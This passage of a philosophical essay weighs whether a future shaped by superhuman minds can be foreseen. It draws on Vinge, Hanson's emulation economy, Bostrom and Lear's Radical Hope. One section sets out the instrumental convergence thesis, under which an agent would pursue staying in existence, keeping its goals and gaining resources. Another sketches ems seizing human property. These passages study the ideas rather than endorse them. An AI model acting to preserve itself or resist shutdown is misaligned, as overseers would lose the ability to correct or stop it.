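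Nagel's people who never develop beyond the age of nine are a harder case for Hanson. They can talk and think abstractly, yet they will never understand Gödel's theorem, so general language may be one threshold among several. As evidence that people can keep learning, Hanson noted that they had found out a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study. He also pointed out that groups understand things no single member does. In the email discussion with Finney and colleagues, Sullivan gave the example of the Boeing 747, which he had heard no one person fully understands. This is good evidence that human understanding can still grow, but it can't rule out a higher threshold, because a species that had not yet reached its limit would have the same record of success.

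But Hanson's reply does defeat the inference from the goldfish. The gap between goldfish and people includes the step to abstract thought, and nobody has identified a step of the same size above it. Without one, the goldfish comparison gives no reason to expect that the future will suddenly become unforeseeable when greater minds arrive. Hanson thought our view fades into "a fog of possibilities", as views of the future usually do, rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He added that our present ideas about minds had first led Vinge to see how strange future beings might be.

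Hal Finney likened people facing a greater mind to a butterfly, which copes with people without understanding them, and accepted that the comparison was unflattering. He added that lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived among people, often at people's expense. By analogy, people might predict some simple aspects of a greater mind's behaviour without understanding most of its thoughts.

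But a cockroach's instincts did not prepare it for the first insecticide. If people are like Finney's insects, they might predict a greater mind's ordinary behaviour well and still miss the one new thing that mattered most to them. His argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that people could predict nothing, but it gives them little reason to feel safe.

The futurist Anders Sandberg worried about how the claim affected people who accepted it. Damien Broderick quoted his complaint that many discussions end with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer may end one with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson repeated the complaint and added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what came later. He asked Vinge to rebuke them in return. Neither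 Hanson nor Sandberg counted the inquiries that had ended this way, but the danger they described is real, because people who are sure that nothing can be found out will not look, and so will not find evidence that they are wrong.

### What Vinge gave up and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human understanding could grasp higher minds at least in a general way, but his intuition still favoured the strong form of his claim, that such minds are unknowable.

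Vinge had also come to find Hanson's picture more plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind is not conscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. Vinge imagined a creature whose conscious mind was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious work. He thought people could imagine being such a creature fairly well, since it would be an extension of their own situation.

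He did not want anyone to stop speculating, either. In the email discussion he said that he liked to speculate about the world after the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. He also said that if the change came slowly, in what he called a soft take-off, thinking about superhuman minds beforehand would be "a matter of life and death". He compared several scenarios, which need not agree with one another, and worked out which early signs would distinguish them. He suggested that one sign of an approaching singularity would be that engineers began to build their most powerful systems by methods closer to biology than to ordinary software engineering.

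These concessions satisfied Hanson on the main point. Writing as a participant, he said that Vinge did not seem to mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. He added that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". But a few days later Hanson gave up trying to hold a focused discussion. He now took Vinge's concept of the singularity to mean little more than that big changes will come when superhuman minds do.

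That is a little unfair, because the mild claim could turn out to be false. People in the 1880s who had never seen electric light could learn from a newspaper roughly how it worked and what it was for. If superhuman minds arrived and people could follow the new inventions just as easily, Vinge would be wrong. The mild claim is weaker than "unknowable", but it is still about how much people will be able to follow.

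### Singularity or horizon

Many writers prefer to speak of a prediction horizon. *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a debate between More, a philosopher, and Kurzweil, an inventor, gives the usual definition, a time beyond which "we can no longer say anything useful about the future". Sandberg had listed the prediction horizon separately from the idea that people will change into something unknowable. Broderick explained that the two differ because a horizon may reflect only our ignorance, and doesn't have to mean that anything beyond it is impossible to understand.

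On this view, horizons are ordinary. In the email thread that included Clemmensen, a correspondent remarked that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998, though Benjamin Franklin did think of preserving bodies for later revival. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, liked the word "horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached the point of incomprehension. Michael Lorrey argued on the email list that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people whose intelligence grew would also see further ahead.

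Vinge granted that a person who became greater than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He still preferred the word "singularity", and gave two reasons in his discussion with Finney and colleagues. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, to which flexible human minds could adapt, while he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human being. The word also suggested to him that whoever travels towards the horizon remains the same person. Vinge doubted this, and compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. He thought "horizon" was the wrong picture of so great a change, even if the child could be called an enhanced embryo.

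Vinge's second reason is the better one, because it identifies something forecasters often assume: that the people at the end of the story will be the people who began it. But his explanation of the term "singularity" supports his critics. He said he had in mind its use in general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. When a model fails, physicists look for a better one. In this sense, a singularity is where one way of forecasting fails, and other ways may still work.

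Writers still use the horizon image, sometimes with another meaning. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, which hides what is inside and lets nothing out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) with the words "We are past the event horizon", then described what he expected from AI in 2026 and 2027. He used the image to mean that there is no way back, not that nobody can see ahead.

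### The version that survives

Vinge kept making the strong claim in interviews. In 1995, according to *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 2010), he said that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity. After the symposium he told Blaschke that the world afterwards was "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side. At 63 he told Reason that events beyond the singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In a 2008 interview reprinted in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people. He was still using the goldfish comparison in a 2019 conversation with Pesce, one of his last interviews before he died in March 2024.

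The flatworm comparison is more quotable in an interview than "qualitatively less understandable," but Vinge probably meant it, since he had always admitted that his intuition favored the strong claim. Still, in these answers he repeats the analogy without supplying the argument he lacked in 1998, and Hanson had already shown where the analogy fails.

The mild claim still holds, and Hanson's remarks about timing suggest how to strengthen it. In the same post, he observed that most thoughtful people accept that it is very hard to picture what our descendants might become after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman minds. Their disagreement was therefore less about how much change people can foresee than it seemed, and more about how soon the world will change beyond that point.

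Suppose that a careful forecaster can say useful things about the next thirty years of change at the usual pace, and that foresight then fades gradually, as Hanson thought. If greater minds fit a century of change into a month, the same forecaster can see about nine days ahead. Foresight would still fade gradually relative to the amount of change, but it would fade so quickly in calendar time that it would seem to stop abruptly.

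How soon the future would become unknowable depends on how fast change happened. Max More, also one of the thirteen commentators, expected a surge but no singularity, because even a superhuman mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate. If he was right, forecasters would have years before the future became unknowable.

A wall of this sort would hide whatever fast change can overturn, such as which companies exist, what people do all day and who is in charge. We could still know whatever stays true however fast things change. Michael Nielsen's example in the symposium was that signals can't travel faster than light, a limit that would apply to a greater mind as much as to us.

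## Partial description from physical limits, incentives and goals

Constraint-based description uses physical law, incentives and known goals to infer broad features of the future without predicting each event, much as someone with a map of a valley can tell where water will collect without having seen it in the rain or knowing the path of any drop.

### Physical limits

Nielsen used this method against Vinge in 1998. He set a low standard for prediction, under which ruling out a possible future counts because the remaining futures become more likely. He was answering what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the attitude that trying to predict new technology is pointless because it will eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Nielsen replied that even if technology becomes that powerful, people still know rather little about what those laws allow and can learn more now.

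Sometimes a new theory reveals a limit. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity implies, though not obviously, that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nobody has seen a message sent into the past, and physicists have theoretical reasons to doubt that it can be done, so Nielsen thought faster-than-light signalling very probably impossible.

Other limits on future machines follow from theories people already have. In 1982 two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so the limit could have been stated more than fifty years earlier. Suppose a copier turns a state *a* into the pair *aa* and a different state *b* into the pair *bb*. Quantum mechanics also allows the combined state *a + b*, and requires the copier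 to act on each part separately, so *a + b* becomes *aa + bb*. But two copies of *a + b* would be *(a + b)(a + b)*, which multiplies out to *aa + ab + ba + bb*. The two results differ, so no copier works for every state.

Computing has limits of this kind too. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A computer could solve it given enough time, but Nielsen thought even modest cases were out of reach in practice. He wrote that the proof also covers quantum computers, but no one has proved that they can't solve the problem efficiently. He also thought machines based on more exotic physics would probably do no better.

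He admitted that these constraints are "arguably not so interesting". A world where nobody can travel faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state could still be very good or very bad. He was also unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, since people forecast these badly even within their own society.

A writer can infer more from physical limits by adding an assumption about who will live under them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines minds that run on computers a thousand times faster than a human brain. A person takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so such a mind would take roughly a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and a signal has to go there and back, so two of these minds could talk without noticing a delay only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. This is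 one reason Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities.

### Incentives and selection

Hanson's book is the most detailed attempt to describe such a world from incentives. He assumes that people learn to scan a human brain and run a computer model with the same connections. He calls this model an em, short for "emulation". An em has the mental habits of the person it came from. Its owner can copy it, or run it faster or slower, but nobody understands brains well enough to improve it beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson also assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability, so employers will want em workers for a long time.

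These assumptions allow social science to be applied to the subject. Most ems are at most what Vinge called weakly superhuman, meaning that they are like people but faster, so some of what economists know about people applies to them. Hanson repeatedly applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields, choosing values that are either likely or simple and usually assuming competitive markets with little regulation.

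Hanson starts with wages. Suppose an em costs ten dollars a day to run and a certain job pays a hundred. Anyone who can copy a qualified em will profit by adding workers until the wage falls towards ten dollars. Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Human populations have not grown that fast in the industrial era, but someone can copy an em as soon as there is a computer to run it on. Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. As a passage in Econlib shows, he assumes that enough ems agree to make copies of themselves and don't organise to keep wages up.

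That range covers very different lives. In a 2016 review also called *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent. He thought Hanson hinted at the higher figure, and worried that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. An em earning 50 per cent more than it needs can take some time off, but one earning only 1 per cent more can hardly stop working.

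The em population follows from wages, because making another em is profitable whenever a job is worth more than the cost of running one. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, each clan might have billions or even trillions of members. Factories could make computers for new workers as quickly as they make other equipment, so Hanson assumes the economy would double every month, compared with about every fifteen years today. After two years at that rate, it would be nearly 17 million times its original size.

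Hanson derives the social life of ems from the same pressures. Poor ems in a competitive world work perhaps twelve hours of each day as they experience it. Short-lived copies called spurs do much of the work, beginning in the morning and ending or retiring once the task is done. Hanson thinks wealth has drawn industrial societies away from the values of farmers, so he expects poorer ems to return to honour, hierarchy and religion.

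A reader should trust the later steps less than the earlier ones because they depend on more assumptions. The claim about wages depends on cheap copying and competition, and the claim about religion also depends on a theory of why rich societies become less religious. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, disputed a related part of that theory at Econlib (2016). He saw almost no correlation between income and conservatism, since richer people tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones.

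Caplan made ten objections. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that six were mainly about his language, but the objection about selection is much more serious. Hanson infers how ems will behave from how people behave, yet he expects nearly all ems to descend from a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the humblest and most robot-like workaholics. *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that he thought at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if employers did this and treated the copies as slaves.

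Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book. He read up on the economics of slavery and, in *Caplan Debate Status*, said he still couldn't find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves. Caplan expected this because he thought most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them, and that humans would at first decide which brains to copy.

Hanson also challenged Caplan to choose five pages at random and see whether their predictions held up against Caplan's criticisms. One of the pages in *Hanson's Predictions* has the argument that an em economy will grow faster because competitors will replace inefficient arrangements sooner. That could be true whether ems are enslaved or free, but Hanson's expectation that ems will usually have a right to suicide would be wrong if they were enslaved. Both men expect fierce selection, and Hanson thinks ems will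 be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists. They disagree about what employers will select for, which depends on the law and on who makes the first copies as well as on competition.

The growth rate has weaker support than the wages. Hanson's evidence includes a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also notes that farming economies grew faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew faster still. He supposes that the next jump will be of similar size, but the pattern has only two jumps, and he calls it a weak clue. Caplan answered that the real world has hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning rules and scarce materials, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

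Hanson's assumptions can also lead to a conclusion he did not draw. He hopes ordinary humans will live like retirees on their investments, since people today rarely rob or kill the retired and ems would depend on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a hundred generations would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40 per cent. This calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, which is probably too simple, but it shows how a small change in an assumption can change the predicted outcome from a comfortable retirement to a disaster.

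In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan wished that Hanson had spent far more time defending his foundations. The assumption about other artificial intelligence now looks especially doubtful, because systems that don't copy a brain have advanced much faster than brain emulation since the book appeared. Hanson's reasoning can still be sound if ems are never built, because he was working out what would follow if they were. He also aimed to describe what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it". A law against copying could therefore prevent his future without refuting his argument, and people who wanted such a law could learn from the book what it would need to prevent.

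### Known goals

In Hanson's world, low wages result from many ems and employers each pursuing their own goals, so nobody has to want low wages. But if one agent or group controlled events, a forecaster would need to know what it wanted.

In the 1998 symposium, Bostrom argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence what those minds value. With very advanced technology, the minds could make the world fit their values. Bostrom suggested listing the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and asking, for each one, which state of the world would contain the most good by that standard. He called each such state an attractor because events would move towards it and then stay there. His track hypothesis was that once history is on a track towards one of these states, it continues to the end.

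If Bostrom was right, a forecaster could reduce an enormous range of futures to a short list, because people would build only minds with values they cared about. In 1998 he described a superintelligence that wants to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, and saw nothing implausible about it except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. But in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, and that one that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with humane values. If strange goals are that easy to produce by accident, a forecaster cannot identify the likely futures by asking what people value, and the list may no longer be short.

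In the same paper, Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may keep human motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even if its final goal is unknown, some intermediate aims would help it reach almost any goal.

Stephen Omohundro had developed this last idea in 2008, calling such aims "basic drives". Bostrom thought the word suggested an urge that tugs at the will. People don't have a drive to fill out tax returns, he observed, but many of them do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other plans. He called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, and discussed five aims that an agent with almost any goal would have reason to pursue:

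- staying in existence, since an agent that is gone cannot work towards its goal;
- keeping its present goal, since a later self with a different goal would work towards something else;
- becoming more intelligent;
- improving its technology;
- acquiring resources.

Even an agent with a modest goal can keep finding uses for more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, check them, and then keep spending resources on rechecking them if it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom used such reasoning to give a rather specific description of a superintelligence with no rivals. It would probably send out self-copying probes, and the region it controlled would grow as a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light.

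He made many exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence, and one that arrives late may find that others have taken all the resources. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, claimed only that convergence makes superintelligent machines "slightly more predictable".

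Recent critics doubt even that much. One imagines an agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires, and argues that nobody should think she is more likely than not to choose what promotes her survival, intelligence, technology or resources. A reader objected that the critic's models contained no actions like the ones on Bostrom's list.

Suppose Sia can either switch herself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she will want to stay on is three in four. But if she is equally likely to prefer being on or being off, and cares about nothing else, it is one in two. Whether "most goals" favour survival depends on how one lists the goals, just as the probability that London would grow depended on how the forecaster divided up the possibilities.

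In practice, people build agents to get things done rather than giving them goals at random. Most useful tasks take time, so an agent built for one usually has some reason to keep running until it finishes. This is a better argument for convergence than counting possible goals, but it is more limited, because the same people could give the agent an overriding aim to stop when asked, if they knew how. Omohundro allowed for this by saying that his drives appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

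### Being sure of the result but not the moves

Bostrom warned that convergence lets us predict a superintelligence's aims but not its specific actions, since it might find plans that would never occur to us. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure what result it will reach.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, gives the usual example from chess. Anyone who could always predict the program Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict every move, but the stronger the program is, the more confident that player can be of losing.

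Uncertainty about a program's next move can be very different in size from uncertainty about whether it will win. Suppose a novice plays a strong program that has ten legal moves. The novice gives each move a probability of 0.1 and is 99 per cent sure that the program will win. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, is calculated by multiplying each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adding up the results. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The novice's uncertainty is about 3.3 bits for the move and 0.08 bits for whether the program will win.

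- For the next move: 10 × 0.1 × log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits.
- For whether the program wins: 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

So the novice is about forty times as uncertain about the next move as about the result. If the program has ten possible moves at each of ten turns, it could play ten billion sequences, but the novice expects nearly all of those it might actually choose to end the same way.

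This looks inconsistent, since the result of a game depends entirely on the moves. Yudkowsky explained it by imagining a second opponent that picks its moves at random, with the same probabilities a weak player would give to a strong player's moves. The weak player is as uncertain about this opponent's next move as about the strong player's, but expects to beat this opponent easily.

Both attitudes can be reasonable if, for example, three of the ten moves are good, the novice can't tell which three, and the strong program always plays a good one.

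| What the novice should expect | Strong program | Random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each particular move | 10% | 10% |
| Uncertainty about the next move | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Probability that the next move is good | 100% | 30% |
| Probability of ten good moves in a row | 100% | About 6 in a million |

The novice knows that the program's move will be good, but can't predict which piece it will move any better than with the random opponent. This describes the move by its function, like the Londoner's claim that clerks would have a quicker way to keep accounts, and here that description gives almost all the information that matters. It also changes how the novice should react to surprises. A bizarre move is probably a blunder if the random opponent makes it, but if the program makes it, the novice has probably missed something.

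A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. This is true in principle, as Sullivan's comparison of old and new computers would suggest, but the calculation would take far too long to be useful in a game. The entry's claim also covers only prediction without a machine.

Predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it is less strange than chess may make it seem. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. He needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and can plan well enough to get there.

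### Where the method stops

Yudkowsky's passenger can predict the destination because he already knows where his friend wants to go. If the friend were driving him to a surprise party, the friend's skill would get him to the party instead of the place he predicted. A more capable agent is more likely to reach its goal, so a forecaster who mistakes the goal will be more confidently wrong about a capable agent than about a clumsy one.

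The novice's 99 per cent also rests on evidence that a forecaster of greater minds would lack. Strong programs have beaten novices many times, they have the same goal in every game, and their opponent is much weaker. Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won one in 1997, and someone who knew only that both players wanted to win could not have predicted either result. If several powerful agents have incompatible goals, knowing those goals is not enough to predict which agent will succeed. The forecaster would therefore first have to decide whether one agent or many will control the future, and if many, would need something more like Hanson's method.

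Chess also has fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, remarks that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. Outside the game, an agent can use facts that nobody else knows. Yudkowsky's example is people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They could understand bringing in cold water from the river, but would not recognise an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

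Those people could still have predicted that somebody would find a better way to cool a house, because they knew what a cool house was. Similarly, the novice can foresee defeat because the rules of chess define winning. Vingean uncertainty requires an outcome that people can already state. If a greater mind wanted something for which we have no concept, we might be right that it would probably succeed, but we would still know almost nothing about the world it made.

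Even when we can state a goal, we may be unable to describe most of the future it would produce. Bostrom admitted this about his own track hypothesis. If we knew that the future would contain as much pleasure as possible, we might still be unable to work out what physical arrangement of the universe would produce it, let alone what such extreme bliss would feel like.

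## Hoping for a good that one cannot yet conceive

People can hope for a good future without being able to say what would be good about it. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear argued that such a hope can be reasonable even for people who have lost the ideas they once used to judge a life. His example is the Crow, a people of the American plains, and their last great traditional chief, Plenty Coups (1848–1932).

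The Crow were nomads who hunted buffalo and fought other tribes for hunting grounds. By the 1880s they had moved to a reservation, where they could no longer make war and could hardly hunt. Near the end of his life, Plenty Coups told his story to Frank Linderman, a writer from Montana, but would not continue it past the move. Shuvera gives Plenty Coups's explanation in *The Chickadee Dream*. When the buffalo went away, he said, the hearts of his people fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

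Things did happen, however. The Crow took up farming, and Plenty Coups showed his crops at agricultural fairs. Lear thought the obvious explanation, that the chief was describing grief, turned a remark about the world into a remark about his state of mind. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview from 2022 or later, Lear said he had asked what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Lear did not claim to know what the chief did mean. His argument is about something that could happen to any people, so it would still hold if Plenty Coups had only been expressing sadness.

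### What the Crow lost

A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, acts of bravery in front of an enemy. In the most important of them, he planted a stake, the coup-stick, in the ground during battle. It marked a line the enemy was not to pass, and the warrior had to hold that line or die. In *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of Lear's book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) reports Lear's explanation that the act mattered so much because the Crow moved with the herds, so their borders moved too, and they had to make rivals recognise each new one.

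Before the reservation, a warrior could try to hold his line and fail. On the reservation he could not even try, because without war between tribes nothing he did with a stick would count as planting a coup-stick. Lear compared two people who want a buffalo burger. One learns that the restaurant has served the last buffalo. The other lives in a future that has no restaurants, where nothing anybody says counts as ordering a meal.

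The loss affected every part of Crow life. Taylor quotes the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before the review. Children of both sexes took their names from a famous man's exploit, women drew honour from their husbands' deeds, and the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Taylor contrasts this with a champion footballer whose sport disappears. The footballer suffers a hard blow but can still be a husband, a churchgoer or a rich man, because those never depended on football. A Crow father without a warrior's skills to pass on was no longer sure what a father was for, and one Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

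The Londoner of 1800 lacked concepts for a life that other people would lead two centuries later. The Crow had to live through this kind of change themselves, when their old concepts no longer applied and they did not yet have new ones.

### Whether the old life became impossible or unintelligible

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, thought the book was a breakthrough but accused Lear of wavering and of confusing a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. He compared the first to the death of the person you love, when you want the old life back, and the second to falling out of love, when you cannot see what the attraction was and would be embarrassed to have the person back.

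By this test, both of Lear's restaurant customers face an impossibility, since both can miss the days of buffalo burgers. Dreyfus's own example of unintelligibility is a person who built a life around buffalo burgers and then became a crusading vegetarian, disgusted that anyone could want one. Dreyfus asked whether heroic fighting had become impossible for Plenty Coups, who buried his coup-stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, or whether Plenty Coups could no longer understand why men would fight over territory and scalp one another.

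Lear had an answer to the criticism before it appeared in print. According to *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008), a reading group's notes on a talk he gave, he distinguished three ways in which marriage might stop making sense. I may no longer understand how I came to marry this person. I may no longer understand the idea of marriage. Or the institution may disappear, as it would if rulers like those in Plato's ideal city abolished all intimacy. I could then still remember what marriage was, but nothing I did could make me married. Lear called this a loss of practical intelligibility. I could still use the concept to describe the past, but not to decide what to do or to make sense of who I am. In his *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), he argued that people overlook this kind of breakdown because they treat the question as one about theoretical understanding.

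This reply clears Lear of confusion, because the second restaurant case is a good example of what he meant. But it doesn't show that the Crow suffered what Dreyfus had in mind, and they probably didn't. Plenty Coups told Linderman that he could say much more about war and horse-stealing, which suggests that he still understood that life. *Adorno on Hope*, a paper comparing Lear with the philosopher Theodor Adorno, also finds that Plenty Coups never had to doubt the worth of the Crow past. Plenty Coups's hope drew heavily on Crow tradition, so people who came to find their own past repellent would be worse off.

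### The dream and the decision

When Plenty Coups was nine, he went alone into the wilderness to seek a vision, as young Crow often did. He fasted, cut off the tip of a finger and begged God to pity him. He then dreamed of a storm that knocked down every tree in a forest except one, which was home to a chickadee, a small bird that the Crow admired for its listening. Plenty Coups told the elders his dream. Yellow-Bear, whom the Crow considered the wisest of them, took it to mean that the buffalo would vanish and white men would take control of the country. He also found advice in it. The tribes that had fought the white man had all been beaten, but the Crow might escape defeat and keep their lands by listening as the chickadee does.

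As chief of the Crow, Plenty Coups joined the United States against the Sioux and other rival tribes. Taylor quotes his explanation that the Crow "plainly saw" this was the only course that might save their country, and that they did not act out of love for the white man or hatred of the Sioux. Plenty Coups also urged the young to go to university so that white people could not use what they knew to oppress the Crow, and he led delegations that successfully lobbied Washington to let the Crow keep control of large territories. Sitting Bull, the Sioux chief, thought such cooperation dishonourable.

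### Why the hope might be reasonable

An ordinary hope is for something whose value the hoper understands, such as a good harvest. Lear called Plenty Coups's hope radical because its object was a future goodness "that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". If such a good arrives, people can recognise it only afterwards, with concepts they have picked up along the way. The case for holding such a hope can be put as an argument:

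1. Human beings are finite, and they often long for goods they do not yet fully understand.
2. What is good may therefore exceed what a people can conceive at any one time.
3. So a people who lose their idea of a good life cannot conclude that no good life is left to them.
4. Despair would stop them looking for one, while hope keeps them looking.
5. So they can reasonably hope for a good they cannot yet describe, as long as they also face what is happening to them.

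The first step is true of much ordinary learning. A child who starts the violin because an older sister plays it doesn't yet know what is good about a Bach partita. The third step is the important one, and it does refute one reason for despair, the inference from "we can't imagine living well" to "we shall not live well".

But the argument supports dread equally well. If goods can exceed what people now conceive, so can evils, and people who cannot picture a good future cannot rule out a worse one either. The catch-all has to cover both unconceived goods and unconceived evils, and none of the five steps makes the goods more likely.

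Whether this matters depends on what someone who hopes is committed to, and Lear's wording varies. *Adorno on Hope* quotes him writing of both the "bare idea" that something good will emerge and the "possibility" that it will. The argument supports the possibility, which is all that hope needs. Believing that good *will* come needs further support. Plenty Coups had some, since the elders took his dream as a message from the spirit world and the Crow believed that God protected them.

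Lear thought people could have such a hope without believing in Providence or in any law of history. Taylor agreed that people can hope to come through without knowing what that will amount to, but he was less certain that they can sustain this hope without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow case can't settle this, because the Crow had a faith.

Most of the practical guidance in this hope came from the figure of the chickadee. Chokr, in a review also called *Radical Hope*, quotes the old description of a chickadee-person as "least in strength but strongest of mind among his kind". Such a person listens whenever others discuss their successes and failures, and learns from both. A Crow could do this without any idea of what the new life would be like. Learning in this way was already a Crow virtue, so practising it did not mean adopting white people's standards.

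Courage was harder to carry over, because the Crow had tied it to the battlefield. Lear used Aristotle's account of courage, as a mean between cowardice and rashness, to describe a "thinner" kind that needs no coup-stick. A person with this courage acts in the face of risk, including the risk of being wrong about what is good, and neither looks away nor lashes out. Lear therefore describes how to behave while the good remains unknown, but not the good itself.

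### Telling hope from wishing

Webb (2025), in *Radical hope and anti-anti-utopianism in the post-apocalyptic academy*, points out an "unnerving resemblance" between radical hope and wishful thinking. He worries that radical hope can also become collaboration with whoever is destroying the old life, or pride in merely enduring. Webb is writing about universities, where an academic may take on more marking every year and think of this as good citizenship.

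Plenty Coups can be defended fairly well against the charge of wishful thinking. A wishful person believes what is pleasant and neglects the evidence against it. The Crow accepted an interpretation of the dream that foretold the loss of nearly everything they valued, and Yellow-Bear supported his advice with a fact about the other tribes that anyone could check. Taylor similarly thinks, about the alliance, that real courage requires seeing the situation clearly, and that Plenty Coups, who never wholly trusted the government, was more rooted in reality than Sitting Bull. Lear declined to say which of them was right.

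This is a better defense of the policy than of the hope. Someone with no hope of any new Crow way of life could have made the same alliance on the same evidence, simply to keep the land.

It also suggests that radical hope by itself cannot guide a choice. Suppose the Crow can either fight or cooperate. Radical hope requires only that each course have some chance of leading to a good they cannot yet conceive. To choose on this ground, the Crow would need to know which chance is larger, and a follower of Sitting Bull could hope just as radically that something good would come of resistance. The chickadee's virtue narrows the choice a little, since people must survive and be willing to listen in order to learn from others. But Plenty Coups chose the alliance because he judged it likelier than fighting to keep the land.

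This would not surprise Taylor, who thought the only general rules for inventing a new way of life were empty ones, such as "find a novel solution from within your own traditions."

### What would show the hope mistaken

The bare commitment that something good will emerge has no deadline, so no event could refute it. More specific hopes can fail. Yellow-Bear's reading included the hope that the Crow would keep their lands, and they kept only part of them. An 1868 treaty left them about eight million acres, and their reservation today covers a little over two million. Unlike many other tribes, they did stay in their own country.

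Chokr doubts that events fully vindicated Plenty Coups. He asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow "in any recognizable and respectable way". If so, the people who flourished were not the people for whom Plenty Coups had hoped.

In *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, the philosopher Nancy Sherman (2009) reads the book as a study of virtue and leadership in the Greek manner, told in the first person, singular and plural, rather than as an account of what people owe each other. She also finds in it a more general question that she associates with Wittgenstein: how does a nation go on when the concepts it lived by are gone, and what would count as going on? Wittgenstein observed that the past uses of a rule do not by themselves settle how to apply it next. Similarly, nothing in the old practice of counting coups settles whether some later act continues it.

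In the Notre Dame interview, Lear described the work of Nina Sanders, the first Crow to curate an exhibition at the Field Museum in Chicago. She had spent a year struggling to design the exhibition, which presented Crow art and history. At a ceremony in the city, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear agreed, and said that Plenty Coups could never have imagined this as counting coups but would have clearly understood its meaning if he had lived to see it.

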